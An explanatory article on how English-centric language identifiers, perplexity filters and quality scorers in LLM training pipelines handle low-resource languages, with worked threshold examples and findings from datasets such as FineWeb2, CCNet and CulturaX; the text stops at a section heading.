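# How English-centric filters and reward models treat training data in low-resource languages

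## How training data is filtered, and why language matters

A large language model learns from text, most of which comes from the public web. Developers score documents with automatic tools, keep those that score well and drop the rest. Later in training, they do much the same with example conversations and candidate answers. Many of these tools were developed mainly around English. Their scores may mean something different for text in Swahili or Khmer, so a document may be kept or dropped for reasons unrelated to its quality. How often this happens, whether the tool wrongly keeps or wrongly drops text, and what the model loses as a result all vary from tool to tool.

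Training data leans towards English before any filter runs. The usual source is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes regular snapshots of the web and acknowledges that its data has always been biased towards English. According to W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by top level domains*, English accounts for 49.7% of the websites whose language is known. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) turned almost 100 of the snapshots into an open dataset of non-English text. They first set aside the documents identified as English, about 40% of the total, which left about 60% for more than a thousand other languages.

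### Where filters act

Language models are usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens. In instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning, it then trains on instruction data, which pairs requests with good answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. Developers use this last stage to shape how helpful and honest the model is and how readily it refuses harmful requests.

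Pretraining filters remove the most data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these filters for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents. They dropped pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases. They then used a language identifier to keep only documents with English text. Together with some sentence-level rules, these steps removed 84.6% of the pool. Deduplication reduced the remaining 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. A quality classifier scored each of these, and the developers ranked the scores within each of 24 topics, so that a page about sport was compared with other pages about sport. They sampled higher-ranked documents more often. In one illustrative curve, the bottom 40% is dropped and the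 top 5% appears seven times.

Developers of an English model can choose to drop other languages, but developers of a multilingual model need a different plan. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss family of open models with 1,811 languages in its pretraining data. For 20 high-resource languages, the developers kept the top third of documents by quality score, and the top tenth in the last stages of pretraining. For all the others, they took a random sample of the same proportion without a quality filter, because the amount of text per language falls so quickly beyond the high-resource ones. Their toxicity filter covered nine languages and removed the worst-scoring 5% in each.

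The *Apertus* developers checked instruction data mostly by reading samples for invented facts, rambling answers and repetitive patterns, a step other developers automate. For preference tuning, they instead used a reward model to score answers from Apertus and five other models to about 380,000 prompts on uncontroversial subjects. For each prompt, they kept one answer that scored higher than all of Apertus's answers and one that scored below the 20th percentile of Apertus's answers.

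### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is a language with little digital text. Where "little" begins is a matter of convention. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, draw the lines by share of Common Crawl and sort 23 languages accordingly:

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages |
|---|---|---|
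| High | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

They use the crawl because developers seldom publish the language mix behind a given model, and they call the share a coarse proxy.

Other papers define the tiers differently. *BYOL* (2026) counts words in FineWeb2 and calls a language low-resource if it has between 5 million and 2 billion, with an "extreme-low" tier below that. *EuroAlpaca* (2026) counts clean tokens in MADLAD-400, another web collection, and sets the low tier below 100 million, which makes Welsh, Irish and Maltese medium-resource and Faroese, Friulian and Asturian low-resource. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) notes that no cut-off is universally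 accepted and tries two: 0.1% of online content, and a ratio of 0.1 between a language's share of online content and its share of the world's native speakers. Under the second, a language with as many native speakers as Spanish, about 6% of humanity, would count as low-resource with less than about 0.6% of online content, six times the first cut-off. Because the definitions vary this much, a finding about "low-resource languages" is hard to interpret unless the languages are named.

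The tiers are also somewhat circular. Common Crawl computes its language shares with an automatic detector, Compact Language Detector 2, which recognises 160 languages, and counts each HTML page under the first language the detector returns. A language outside the 160 gets no share. The detector's mistakes on small languages therefore affect the same statistics that are used to classify those languages as small.

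### Scores and thresholds

Nearly every filter gives each text a numerical score and compares it with a threshold to decide what to do with the text. Even a simple rule like "drop pages where few lines end in punctuation" works this way, because it calculates the share of lines that end in punctuation and drops pages below a cut-off.

Language identification (LID) software labels a text with the language it is in. It normally attaches a confidence score to the label, and developers discard documents that score below some threshold. Penedo and colleagues point out that text in a language the software has no label for is either discarded or labeled as another language.

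Perplexity measures how much a text surprises a language model, per token. For a text of N tokens, where the model gives token x_i the probability p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) after seeing the tokens before it,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

If a language model gives every token in a text a probability of 1 in 20, the text's perplexity is 20. A perplexity filter keeps text with low values, on the assumption that fluent prose is predictable and junk is not. This assumption is known to fail in some cases, even in English. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) observe in *propella-1* that fluent nonsense passes the filter, while code and conversation score badly under a model trained on Wikipedia.

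A quality classifier is a small model that scores a document on how useful it is as training text. In the recipe that Idahl and colleagues call dominant since 2024, a large language model grades a sample of documents for educational value, a small classifier learns to reproduce the grades, and the classifier then scores the whole crawl. An older recipe instead trains the classifier to tell a chosen set of good texts from random web pages. Either way, the classifier's scores reflect somebody's examples of good text. Three of the best-known systems, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, work only on English.

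An outlier filter removes examples that look unusual compared with the rest of the dataset. It can help defend against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples among ordinary ones.

The last two scorers are mostly used to judge answers. A reward model is trained on preference data, typically pairs of answers with the better one marked, to score the quality of any answer. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare texts. It needs no special training, and the wording of the prompt sets its criteria, as preference data does for a reward model.

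The threshold for keeping scored documents can be global, with one cut-off score for every language, or per-language, with a separate cut-off for each, such as the top 10% of documents in that language. Two widely used multilingual datasets applied global thresholds for language confidence: mC4 kept documents above 70%, and CC-100 kept those above 50%. Penedo and colleagues tested different cut-offs by training small models on the resulting data. Arabic and Russian did best with thresholds above 0.8, while Swahili did best at around 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages labelled as Swahili. The team settled on a formula that sets each language's cut-off one standard deviation below its median confidence, but never under 0.3 or over 0.9.

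The study compared several ways of adapting English cut-offs to other languages for rules about repetition, word length and punctuation. The cut-off could stay the same as in English, remove the same fraction of text as in English, remove a flat 10%, sit the same number of standard deviations from the mean, or be scaled by the ratio of the two languages' medians. Across 207 training runs in nine languages, no method was best in every case. Removing a flat 10% worked best for one group of rules, removing the same fraction as in English for another, and matching the number of standard deviations for a third.

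### Bad ranking and shifted levels

A scorer can fail in a new language in two ways. It may rank texts badly within the language, so that a careful article in Sinhala scores below spam in Sinhala. Or it may rank them well but score the whole language too high or too low, so that a cut-off chosen for English keeps both the article and the spam or removes both.

Bad ranking and shifted scores need different measurements and different fixes. Pairwise accuracy, which is how often a scorer ranks the better of two answers higher, detects bad ranking but not a shift, because adding the same amount to every score in a language doesn't change which answer scores higher. A shift changes the retention rate, which is the share of a dataset that a filter keeps, or, for answers, the acceptance rate, which is the share that score above a threshold. Moving the threshold corrects a shift, but only a better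 scorer corrects bad ranking. A single rule can have both faults. For example, a rule that counts lines ending in punctuation gives every document zero in a script without sentence-final punctuation, so no threshold can separate good documents from bad ones.

A made-up example shows how much damage a shift can do when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a pool of one million documents is 97% English and 3% a second language. Log-perplexity is normally distributed in each language with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its mean is 3.0 for English and 4.0 for the second language (perplexities of about 20 and 55). The documents are equally good in both languages, and the second language scores higher only because the model was trained on less of it.

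A developer who bases the cutoff on English sets it at 3.64, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the English mean, and keeps the 90% of English documents that score below it. The same cutoff is 0.72 standard deviations below the second language's mean, so it keeps only about 24% of that language's documents. Roughly 7,000 of 30,000 survive, and the language's share of the pool falls from 3% to about 0.8%. A stricter filter reduces that share much further. If the developer keeps only the best 10% of English, the cutoff drops to about 2.36, which leaves 97,000 English documents and around 15 in the second language.

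Setting a separate threshold for each language fixes this. With a cutoff of 4.64 for the second language, both languages keep 90% of their documents and the second language's share stays at 3%. But this works only if the developer knows which language each document is in. Suppose that half the documents labeled as the second language are really English. English scores better on this model, so if a rule kept the top 10% of documents with that label, about 99% of those kept would be English. Only 0.2% of the documents actually in the second language would be kept.

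The example also assumes part of its conclusion, that the two sets of documents are equally good. In a real crawl, a higher average perplexity might mean that the model has learned the language poorly, or that the pages are worse, with more machine translation and leftover menu text. If the pages are worse, a global threshold correctly removes more of them, and a per-language threshold would keep bad pages to fill a quota. Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond retention rates, such as ratings by people who read the language, scores for the same text in two languages, or a comparison of models trained on each version of the data.

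A shift in scores does not always count against the smaller language. Perplexity is an average per token, and the software that splits text into tokens often breaks words in a low-resource language into many short pieces. The pieces after the first can be easy to predict, which lowers the average. Reward models have no fixed zero point, and their scores for a language could shift up or down.

Some training methods are unaffected by uniform shifts in reward. In preference tuning, *Apertus* replaces an answer's raw reward with its percentile among ten of the model's own answers to the same prompt. If the reward model adds a constant to the reward of every Yoruba answer, the percentiles of Yoruba answers to a Yoruba prompt stay the same. But if it ranks Yoruba answers badly, the percentiles are wrong too. The cases below include both faults and follow the order of a training pipeline. The first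 concerns the label that every per-language threshold depends on.

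## Language identification: text given the wrong label

Language identification runs near the start of most pipelines, and all later steps that vary by language, from lists of common words to thresholds on reward scores, rely on its labels. An identifier can give a Yoruba page the wrong label, which removes the page from the Yoruba data. It can also label English pages as Yoruba. When a language has few pages, mislabeled pages can outnumber the real ones even if the identifier rarely makes mistakes.

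### How identifiers work

Most large pipelines use small, fast classifiers built on fastText, a method described in *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026). The classifier splits a text into words and character n-grams, which are short runs of letters such as "ing" or "sch". Each word or n-gram has a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The classifier adds these vectors, and one further layer turns the sum into a score for each language. A softmax function then converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1. The classifier doesn't use grammar or meaning directly. The method works because most languages have very different mixes of letter sequences, and it is less reliable when the mixes are similar.

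GlotLID and OpenLID both use fastText. GlotLID has labels for about 2,000 languages. OpenLID has about 200, because its developers accept only training text with open licences. Common Crawl's language statistics come from Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2), an older and simpler probabilistic classifier trained on web pages. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues ruled out larger neural identifiers, which they judged too slow and expensive to run on a whole crawl.

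Language identifiers tend to label text in a language they don't support as a related language that they do. This was one reason Penedo and colleagues chose GlotLID, which covers more languages and has separate labels for different scripts and for noise such as garbled encodings. They compared it with an older fastText identifier covering 176 languages by training models on the pages each one selected. The models trained on GlotLID's pages were better in the higher-resource languages and slightly worse in the lower-resource ones, which the team accepted for the sake of wider coverage.

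The text used to train language identifiers on rare languages is mostly religious. One collection of parallel Bible translations covers over 1,000 languages, and for many of them hardly any other labelled text exists. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) point out in *CommonLID* that an identifier trained on religious text must then recognise the same languages in web text, which differs in subject and style. Test scores can hide poor performance on web text, because the test text for these languages is often from the Bible too.

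In 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in the finished FineWeb2 dataset, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Penedo and colleagues give two explanations: many languages have little else online, and an identifier trained on scripture is best at finding scripture. Measuring how much each contributes would require looking for pages in these languages without using an identifier.

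### Why small languages fill with foreign text

The quality of a language's data depends on precision, the share of pages under its label that really are in the language. On a web crawl, precision depends heavily on how common the language is:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{x\cdot\text{recall}}{x\cdot\text{recall}+(1-x)\cdot\text{fpr}}$$

Here x is the language's true share of the crawl. Recall is the share of the language's pages that get the right label. The false positive rate, fpr, is the share of all other pages that wrongly get the language's label.

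Suppose a language has 100,000 pages in a crawl of 10 billion, a share of 0.00001. An identifier with a recall of 0.95 finds 95,000 of them. If it also gives the label to one in 10,000 of the other pages (a false positive rate of 0.0001), it adds about a million pages in other languages, and precision is about 9%. If the false positive rate is one in a million, it finds the same 95,000 pages but adds only about 10,000 in other languages, and precision is about 90%.

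A large language barely notices such errors. With 40% of the crawl, the same recall and the higher error rate, precision is 99.98%.

The problem is also hard to see in benchmarks, because they usually contain similar amounts of text in each language. In a test with equal amounts of text in 200 languages, each language's share, x, is 0.005. The identifier that reached 9% precision on the crawl would reach about 98% on this test.

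Fedorova and colleagues report that the baseline identifier in *Language ID in the Wild* (2020), by Isaac Caswell and colleagues, had a median F1 of 98% on benchmark data but a median precision of 5% when people checked the text it had collected from the web. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are.

Two years later, Julia Kreutzer and colleagues audited published web datasets in *Quality at a Glance*. According to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, the audit found that many large datasets had inaccurate language labels. In *What Language is This?*, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) cite the same audit as evidence that low-resource data contains HTML code and snippets of high-resource languages.

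Raising the confidence threshold removes mislabeled pages, but it also discards real pages on which the classifier's confidence is low. Suppose that a stricter threshold in the example cuts the error rate from one in 10,000 to one in a million, while recall falls from 0.95 to 0.3. Precision rises from 9% to 75%, but the filter discards another 65,000 real pages. Those pages are probably not a random sample. If the identifier was trained on the Bible in that language, the stricter threshold is likely to discard informal writing first.

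### How FineWeb2 cleans its labels

Penedo and colleagues used several steps to remove text in other languages without losing too much text in the target language. They began with the per-language confidence thresholds described earlier, which they set with a formula. In their training tests on nine languages, the formula's thresholds were in or very near the best-performing range for seven. The Hindi threshold was too strict, removing over 20% of the pages when the best thresholds removed 5% to 10%. This probably reduced quality only slightly, since the Hindi models differed by only about half a point at the relevant thresholds. The Chinese threshold was too lenient.

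The results were more striking for Swahili, where the average benchmark score was 8.8% with no threshold and between 10.9% and 11.6% with thresholds that removed 50% to 70% of the pages. Much of the text GlotLID labelled Swahili was therefore poor training data for a Swahili model, because it was either in another language or junk. But each model trained on the same number of tokens, so the test measures the quality of the remaining text and not the disadvantage of having less of it.

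The pipeline also drops any document with fewer than two stopwords from its labeled language. Stopwords are very common words, such as "the" in English. Dagbani, a language with around a million speakers and little presence online, still had 2 terabytes of text after language filtering. The team looked through it and found mostly English and German, even though the stopword rule ought to catch most foreign text.

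The stopword list was at fault because Penedo and colleagues had compiled it from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often copy English articles to translate later. The list therefore contained many English words. Wikipedia is also common training data for language identifiers, and the team suspects that the copied articles caused the wrong labels too. After they removed the English from the Wikipedia data and compiled a new list, the filter removed over 99% of the text labelled Dagbani.

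The last step applies only to languages where contamination remained high. For each language, the team listed words that are common there and rare elsewhere. They measured this with a word's affinity to a language:

$$\text{affinity}(t,\ell)=\frac{\text{count of word } t \text{ in language } \ell}{\text{count of word } t \text{ in all languages}}$$

A word went on the list if its affinity exceeded 0.85. The team then drew 10,000 documents per language and counted how many contained no listed word. In about a third of 1,900 languages, over 10% of the documents had none. For those languages, the pipeline drops documents without a listed word.

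This rule works poorly for languages that share most of their words with a larger one. The list for Nigerian Pidgin was short, and the filter removed real Pidgin, including sports pages from the BBC's Pidgin service. So the team added an exception for pages whose web addresses contain a clue, such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng".

Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

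| Language | Precision before the wordlist | Precision after | Real documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.45% | 94.90% | 97.77% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.10% | 27.21% | 95.24% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.75% | 4.14% | 88.57% |

The filter worked well for Bavarian. It raised the share of documents actually in Gilaki about thirteenfold, yet nearly three quarters of the remaining documents are still in some other language. It hardly helped with Moroccan Arabic. The percentages imply that 35 of the 2,000 documents were really in Moroccan Arabic, and that the filter kept 31 of them along with about 718 others. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the poor representation of Moroccan Arabic in the identifier's training data. They could have required more listed words per document, but this would have needed tuning by hand and might have removed more correctly labelled text.

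The last column covers only documents that GlotLID had already labelled correctly. A Moroccan Arabic page that GlotLID had labelled as Standard Arabic was never in the sample, so if there are many such pages, the share of all real pages that survive must be lower than these figures.

### Tests on real web text

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID to measure how well language identifiers perform on web text. Speakers marked which lines of web pages were in their language, producing a dataset of 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties. The team tested eight identifiers on it. The table shows two average F1 scores for each identifier, one over all 109 varieties and one over only those the identifier has a label for.

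| Identifier | Varieties covered | F1, all varieties | F1, covered varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96 | 60.4 | 68.6 |
| CLD2 | 68 | 49.5 | 79.3 |
| fastText (Meta's 218-language version) | 74 | 49.3 | 72.6 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 47.4 | 68.0 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 46.4 | 57.8 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 39.3 | 61.3 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 34.3 | 66.2 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 9.2 | 43.5 |

GlotLID does best overall because it covers the most varieties. CLD2 does best on the varieties it covers, but those are fewer and mostly larger, so the two scores in the last column aren't directly comparable. The drop in scores from cleaner text is easier to interpret. On the languages it covers, GlotLID scores 96.5 on FLORES+, a benchmark of professionally translated sentences, and 93.0 on Bible text.

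Many of GlotLID's mistakes involve short lines full of names. It labelled an English list of football clubs as Banjar, a language of Indonesia, and the title of a Fauré piano quartet as Afrikaans. Errors like these put English text into the data for small languages.

It was impractical to have volunteers read random web pages until they found one in a language such as Ligurian, so the team built the dataset mostly from pages that existing identifiers had already assigned to a language. Text that every identifier misses is therefore largely absent, and the average scores may be too high. The averages also give each variety the same weight, although Uzbek has 43,189 lines and Polish has one.

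While cleaning the data, the team found that many lines volunteers had marked as another language were English, so they ran a separate identifier, langid.py, to find and remove them. It wrongly flagged too many real lines in Irish Gaelic, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona as English, so the team exempted all five languages from this step. Nigerian Pidgin is close to English, but Shona and Southern Sotho are Bantu languages that share little with English beyond the alphabet. An automatic pipeline that removed English the same way would have deleted those lines unless someone had checked.

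Large language models did not solve the problem either. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues compared GlotLID with four OpenAI models on about 15,000 samples from several test sets, including CommonLID. The best of the four, GPT-5 (2025), had an F1 of 66.6 on African languages, compared with 90.6 for GlotLID. On 76 widely supported languages, the scores were nearly level, at 91.8 for GPT-5 and 93.5 for GlotLID. Some of GlotLID's lead on African languages may come from the Bible text in the samples, since GlotLID trained on a lot of Bible text.

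### Dialects, close relatives and mixed text

The formula treats every page as belonging to exactly one language, but many pages don't. Of the CommonLID lines that more than one volunteer labelled, 2,043 had two different labels, and in 1,218 of these both labels were kinds of Arabic. Arabic dialects overlap with one another and with the standard language, so speakers can reasonably disagree. A Norwegian speaker who rechecked a benchmark for Fedorova and colleagues found that 40% of the samples labelled Nynorsk were also valid Bokmål, the other written standard of Norwegian. An identifier that returns a single label can give a correct answer for such a sample and still be marked wrong.

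Mixed-language text is also hard to label. CommonLID's annotators labeled each mixed line with its dominant language. If no language dominated, the team kept several copies of the line with different labels. FineWeb2 assigns one label to a whole document, so a page with a Yoruba article and English comments counts as entirely Yoruba or entirely English.

OpenLID-v3 attempts to fix several faults of this kind. Its predecessor, OpenLID-v2, labelled the text of HPLT 3.0, another very large multilingual web dataset. OpenLID-v2 could identify Serbian only in Cyrillic script, although many Serbs write in Latin script. It labelled Serbian in Latin script as Bosnian or Croatian, and a manual check found that half of the dataset's text labelled Bosnian was Serbian.

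The label for Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy, had become what the developers call a trash bin, collecting text that had no proper label of its own. OpenLID-v2 labelled 31% of the Occitan samples in one benchmark as Ligurian. Fedorova and colleagues found that the benchmark itself had mislabelled four of the seven "Occitan" translations, which were in Francoprovençal, a related language that OpenLID-v2 had no label for.

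For the new version, the team added training text for Serbian in Latin script and a label for text that isn't language, such as code. They also merged eight Arabic dialects into a single Arabic label. Merging removes a source of error, but a developer who uses the merged label can't set a separate threshold for Moroccan Arabic or count how much of it a later filter removes.

OpenLID-v3 did better than OpenLID-v2 but still poorly on a set of Twitter users, the most web-like of its tests for Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. Precision rose from 17% to 37% for Bosnian, and recall rose from zero to 31% for Serbian in Latin script.

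The team also tried keeping text only if OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreed on the label. This gave the fewest false positives on all three general benchmarks, and the developers used it to produce HPLT 4.0. However, it lowered recall for some small languages. On a test with Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, average precision rose from 97.6% with GlotLID alone to 98.5%, but recall fell from 75% to 69%. The rule removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On the Twitter users, the two identifiers never agreed on a correct label, so the rule correctly identified no Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian.

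### Learning a language from fewer examples

UniLID, from Meister and colleagues, uses a different method that needs less training text. It borrows from the software that splits text into tokens for language models. All languages share one vocabulary of word pieces, and each language ℓ has its own table of probabilities φ_ℓ for those pieces. To label a text s, UniLID finds the most probable way to split it in each language and picks the language with the highest total:

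$$\hat{\ell}=\arg\max_{\ell}\;\max_{v_1\cdots v_M=s}\;\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\phi_\ell(v_m)$$

Here v_1 to v_M are the pieces that join to form s. The tables are independent, so a developer can add a language without retraining the others.

UniLID's advantage over fastText is largest where training data is scarce. With five training samples for each of 235 languages, UniLID labelled 69% of test texts correctly, against 10.5% for fastText. With 50 samples each, it reached 93%. On 14 regional varieties of French, Spanish, Portuguese, English and the Bosnian-Croatian-Montenegrin-Serbian group, its average F1 was 0.72, against 0.53 for fastText. Part of that gap comes from Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, where fastText scored zero, but these three had only 36 test examples between them.

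The remaining errors help explain how a trash bin forms. UniLID gives a small fixed probability to any word piece that never appeared in a language's training text. In the basic version, this probability was higher for languages with less training text. An unfamiliar piece therefore counted against a large language more than against a small one, so UniLID tended to label foreign text as one of the small languages. Languages with little data, together with four unusual larger ones, accounted for 3.8% of the test lines but 32.5% of the false positives.

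Correcting the shifted scores reduces this problem. Meister and colleagues capped that probability at the same value for every language. They also rechecked close calls that had gone to one of the problem languages and reassigned some to a runner-up outside that group. For languages with fewer than 500 training samples, average F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.78. Across 1,940 labels, on test data not used to choose the corrections, the overall average rose from 0.916 to 0.949, compared with 0.933 for FastText.

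On the full test set, the average false positive rate was 0.0000271 for fastText and 0.0000177 for the corrected UniLID. For the language with 100,000 pages in 10 billion, and a recall of 0.95, those rates would give a precision of about 26% and 35%. This is an improvement, but most of the pages labelled as that language would still be in other languages. On other kinds of text, GlotLID's released model beats the corrected UniLID, with an F1 of 0.968 against 0.932 on translated Wikipedia-style sentences and 0.871 against 0.842 on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

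### Language labels in instruction data

The problem differs for instruction data, because the developer often knows which language each item is supposed to be in. Chitale, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *UPDESH*, used large language models to produce 9.5 million items in English and 13 Indian languages. They then ran IndicLID, a language identifier for Indian languages, and dropped items with a confidence score below 0.75. They also dropped items with too much repetition.

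For most tasks, the two rules removed under 2% of the items. Reasoning tasks with a few worked examples lost 3.8%, partly because much of the Urdu text was repetitive. Translation from English lost 17%, or about 39,000 of 229,400 items, while translation into English lost 0.6%. Assamese had the highest drop rate in translation from English. Chitale and colleagues explain that the model had often written Bengali when they asked for Assamese, which is closely related and uses nearly the same script. The filter correctly removed those items, which would have taught a model to answer Assamese requests in Bengali.

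The same closeness makes Assamese hard to identify, so a single cut-off of 0.75 could also remove good Assamese text. The published drop rates combine all the languages and don't separate items in the wrong language from items in the right language that got low confidence scores. Native speakers rated 2,000 items from the dataset in five languages, including Assamese, and almost never gave the lowest mark. Those ratings suggest that the text the filter kept is good. To estimate how much it wrongly removed, speakers would have to read a sample of the rejected Assamese items.

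Some developers want instruction data in only one or two languages, just as the Olmo 3 team wanted only English web pages for pretraining. Their pipelines remove good Assamese text even if every label is correct, and a better language identifier would remove it more reliably. Labeling errors matter mainly for the languages the developer wants to keep. Requests are often a single short line, and GlotLID's mistakes on CommonLID suggest that an English-only filter could remove an English request made up mostly of names.

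## Perplexity filters: the CCNet pipeline and its successors

After a pipeline sorts web pages by language, it has to separate good text from junk in each language. A common method is to train a small language model on a language's Wikipedia and prefer pages with low perplexity under that model. This needs no English data, so English can't bias the scores directly. A low-resource language can still fare badly if its Wikipedia is small or low-quality, or if the developer picks a bad cut-off or compares scores across languages.

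### How CCNet scores pages

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019) describe the Facebook AI pipeline that introduced this kind of filter. They ran it on the February 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, which contained about 3 billion pages.

The pipeline begins by removing duplicate paragraphs, which made up 70% of the text. It lowercases each paragraph, strips accents and punctuation, and replaces digits with a placeholder. It then computes a hash, a short code that is the same for identical text, and removes paragraphs with repeated hashes. Many of these are menus and cookie warnings, often in English on pages in other languages. Removing them before language identification helped low-resource languages most. When identification came first, the identifier labelled many pages in these languages as English or couldn't identify their language.

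Next, a fastText identifier with 176 languages labels each page, and the pipeline discards pages with a confidence of 0.5 or less.

The pipeline then gives each remaining page a perplexity score. For each of 48 languages, the team trained a tokenizer and a 5-gram model on Wikipedia. A 5-gram model is crude but fast enough to score billions of pages. It predicts each token from the four before it, using counts of sequences in its training text, and falls back on shorter sequences when it has no count for a long one.

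Finally, for each language with a scoring model, the pipeline sorts the pages by perplexity and splits them into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. Most of the dataset's 174 languages have no scoring model, so their pages stay together in one unscored group.

To test the perplexity ranking, Wenzek and colleagues trained word vectors separately on the head, middle and tail thirds of the data and measured how accurately the vectors solved analogies. In English, accuracy fell from 77.9% for the head to 74.2% for the middle and 62.0% for the tail. In Polish, it fell from 65.3% to 62.8% and then 59.9%. The ranking therefore worked in both languages, though the gap between head and tail was much smaller in Polish. The test included no low-resource language.

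In another experiment, which did include Urdu, a model trained on the head of the Urdu web data scored 64.3% on a language-understanding test, against 57.3% for one trained on Urdu Wikipedia. But the web data was about 20 times larger, and no model was trained on unfiltered Urdu pages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter contributed to the gain.

Wenzek and colleagues found perplexity a fairly good proxy for quality, but some valid text, such as chatty blog comments and jargon-heavy specialist forums, ended up in the tail because its vocabulary was very different from Wikipedia's. They thought such text could be useful, so they deleted nothing based on the score.

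The CCNet paper also reports that perplexities bunched tightly in some languages and spread widely in others. It suggests that this may be due to differences in the size of each Wikipedia rather than a shortage of good pages in some languages. The English model was trained on 534M of text and the Gujarati model on 12M. The paper gives no unit for these figures, and they don't match the Wikipedia sizes it reports elsewhere, which are 16 GB for English and 88 MB for Gujarati. On either set of figures, the Gujarati model had far less training text.

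Because CCNet splits each language into its own thirds, a weak Gujarati model can't push Gujarati pages into the tail as a group, but it can still rank them badly. With few sequences to count, the model will assign high perplexity to a larger share of ordinary Gujarati phrases, and good pages that use them may fall into the tail.

### What later pipelines deleted

Later developers did delete pages with high perplexity, usually along with pages that failed other tests. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data for BLOOM, an open multilingual model. About 38% of that data came from OSCAR, a dataset extracted from Common Crawl. Native speakers of 13 languages set the cut-offs for perplexity and several other measures, using a tool that showed which documents each choice would remove. The team took OSCAR text only in those 13 languages,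 so BLOOM's other natural languages got nothing from OSCAR.

In *CulturaX*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted a method that would work for 167 languages without recruiting speakers of each. They calculated 12 measures for every document, including its perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. They removed documents above the 90th percentile for their language on perplexity, or below the 10th on measures where a high value is good. They chose these cutoffs because they gave the best data of several pairs tested on a sample of languages.

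The two methods treated the same languages very differently. The table shows the share of documents each method removed before deduplication, with all measures combined. The CulturaX figures are calculated from its document counts before and after this filtering step.

| Language | ROOTS: speakers set cut-offs | CulturaX: percentiles set cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 48.8% | 34% |
| Hindi | 25.7% | 38% |
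| Catalan | 21.1% | 39% |
| Arabic | 20.3% | 36% |
| English | 17.2% | 38% |
| Indonesian | 10.4% | 46% |

Bengali lost more data than any other language in ROOTS, but the least of the 42 largest languages in CulturaX. The source data differed, since CulturaX combined several versions of OSCAR with mC4, but the filtering methods would produce different results even on identical data. In ROOTS, a speaker of the language who saw a lot of junk could set a strict cut-off. CulturaX's percentile rule removes about a tenth of the documents on each measure regardless of their quality, and the total removed depends mainly on how often different measures flag the same documents.

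Speakers can also misjudge a cut-off because they see only a sample of the data. Nguyen and colleagues found that some of the ROOTS cut-offs lay almost outside the range of values in the full data, so those filters removed hardly anything. This might explain low removal rates such as Basque's 5.2%, but so could cleaner Basque pages.

A developer can also take the percentile from clean text instead of from the crawl. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to generate synthetic training text in Indian languages, set each language's cut-off at the 80th percentile of perplexity in a clean validation set. The share of text removed can then vary with the quality of the data. But this rule rejects a fifth of the clean validation text by design, and the developers found that it flagged good text in some languages, so they raised the cut-offs for those languages by hand.

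*WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports how much data a perplexity cut-off removes on its own. The dataset covers Thai, Russian, Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese, which the paper calls low-resource languages, although all five are above the 0.1% line. The team scored pages with 5-gram models trained on Wikipedia and compared the Korean scores with manual quality labels. Most pages scoring above 0.2 were labelled poor quality, so the team discarded them. (The scores must have been rescaled, because perplexity can't be lower than 1.) The cut-off removed 37% of the Korean data and 30% to 50% of the data in the other languages.

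Much of that text was probably bad. Inspectors rated only 44.5% of a sample of more than 20,000 documents as high quality. The most common fault, in 33.5%, was irrelevant content such as leftover web code. Lack of fluency, which perplexity measures most directly, affected just 2.3%. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the high-quality documents scored above the cut-off, and they describe the choice of cut-off only for Korean. A removal rate of 50% in another language could therefore result from worse pages, a weaker scoring model or a cut-off that suits Korean better.

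Removal rates for languages with less data can be much lower. *DCAD-2000* (2025) treats cleaning as anomaly detection, removing documents that look unusual. It removed about 7% of Welsh and Kyrgyz documents, 9% of Somali and 12% of Luxembourgish. However, much of its text came from FineWeb2 and other already-filtered collections, so these rates don't show that a milder method would be enough for a raw crawl.

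### When Wikipedia is a poor reference

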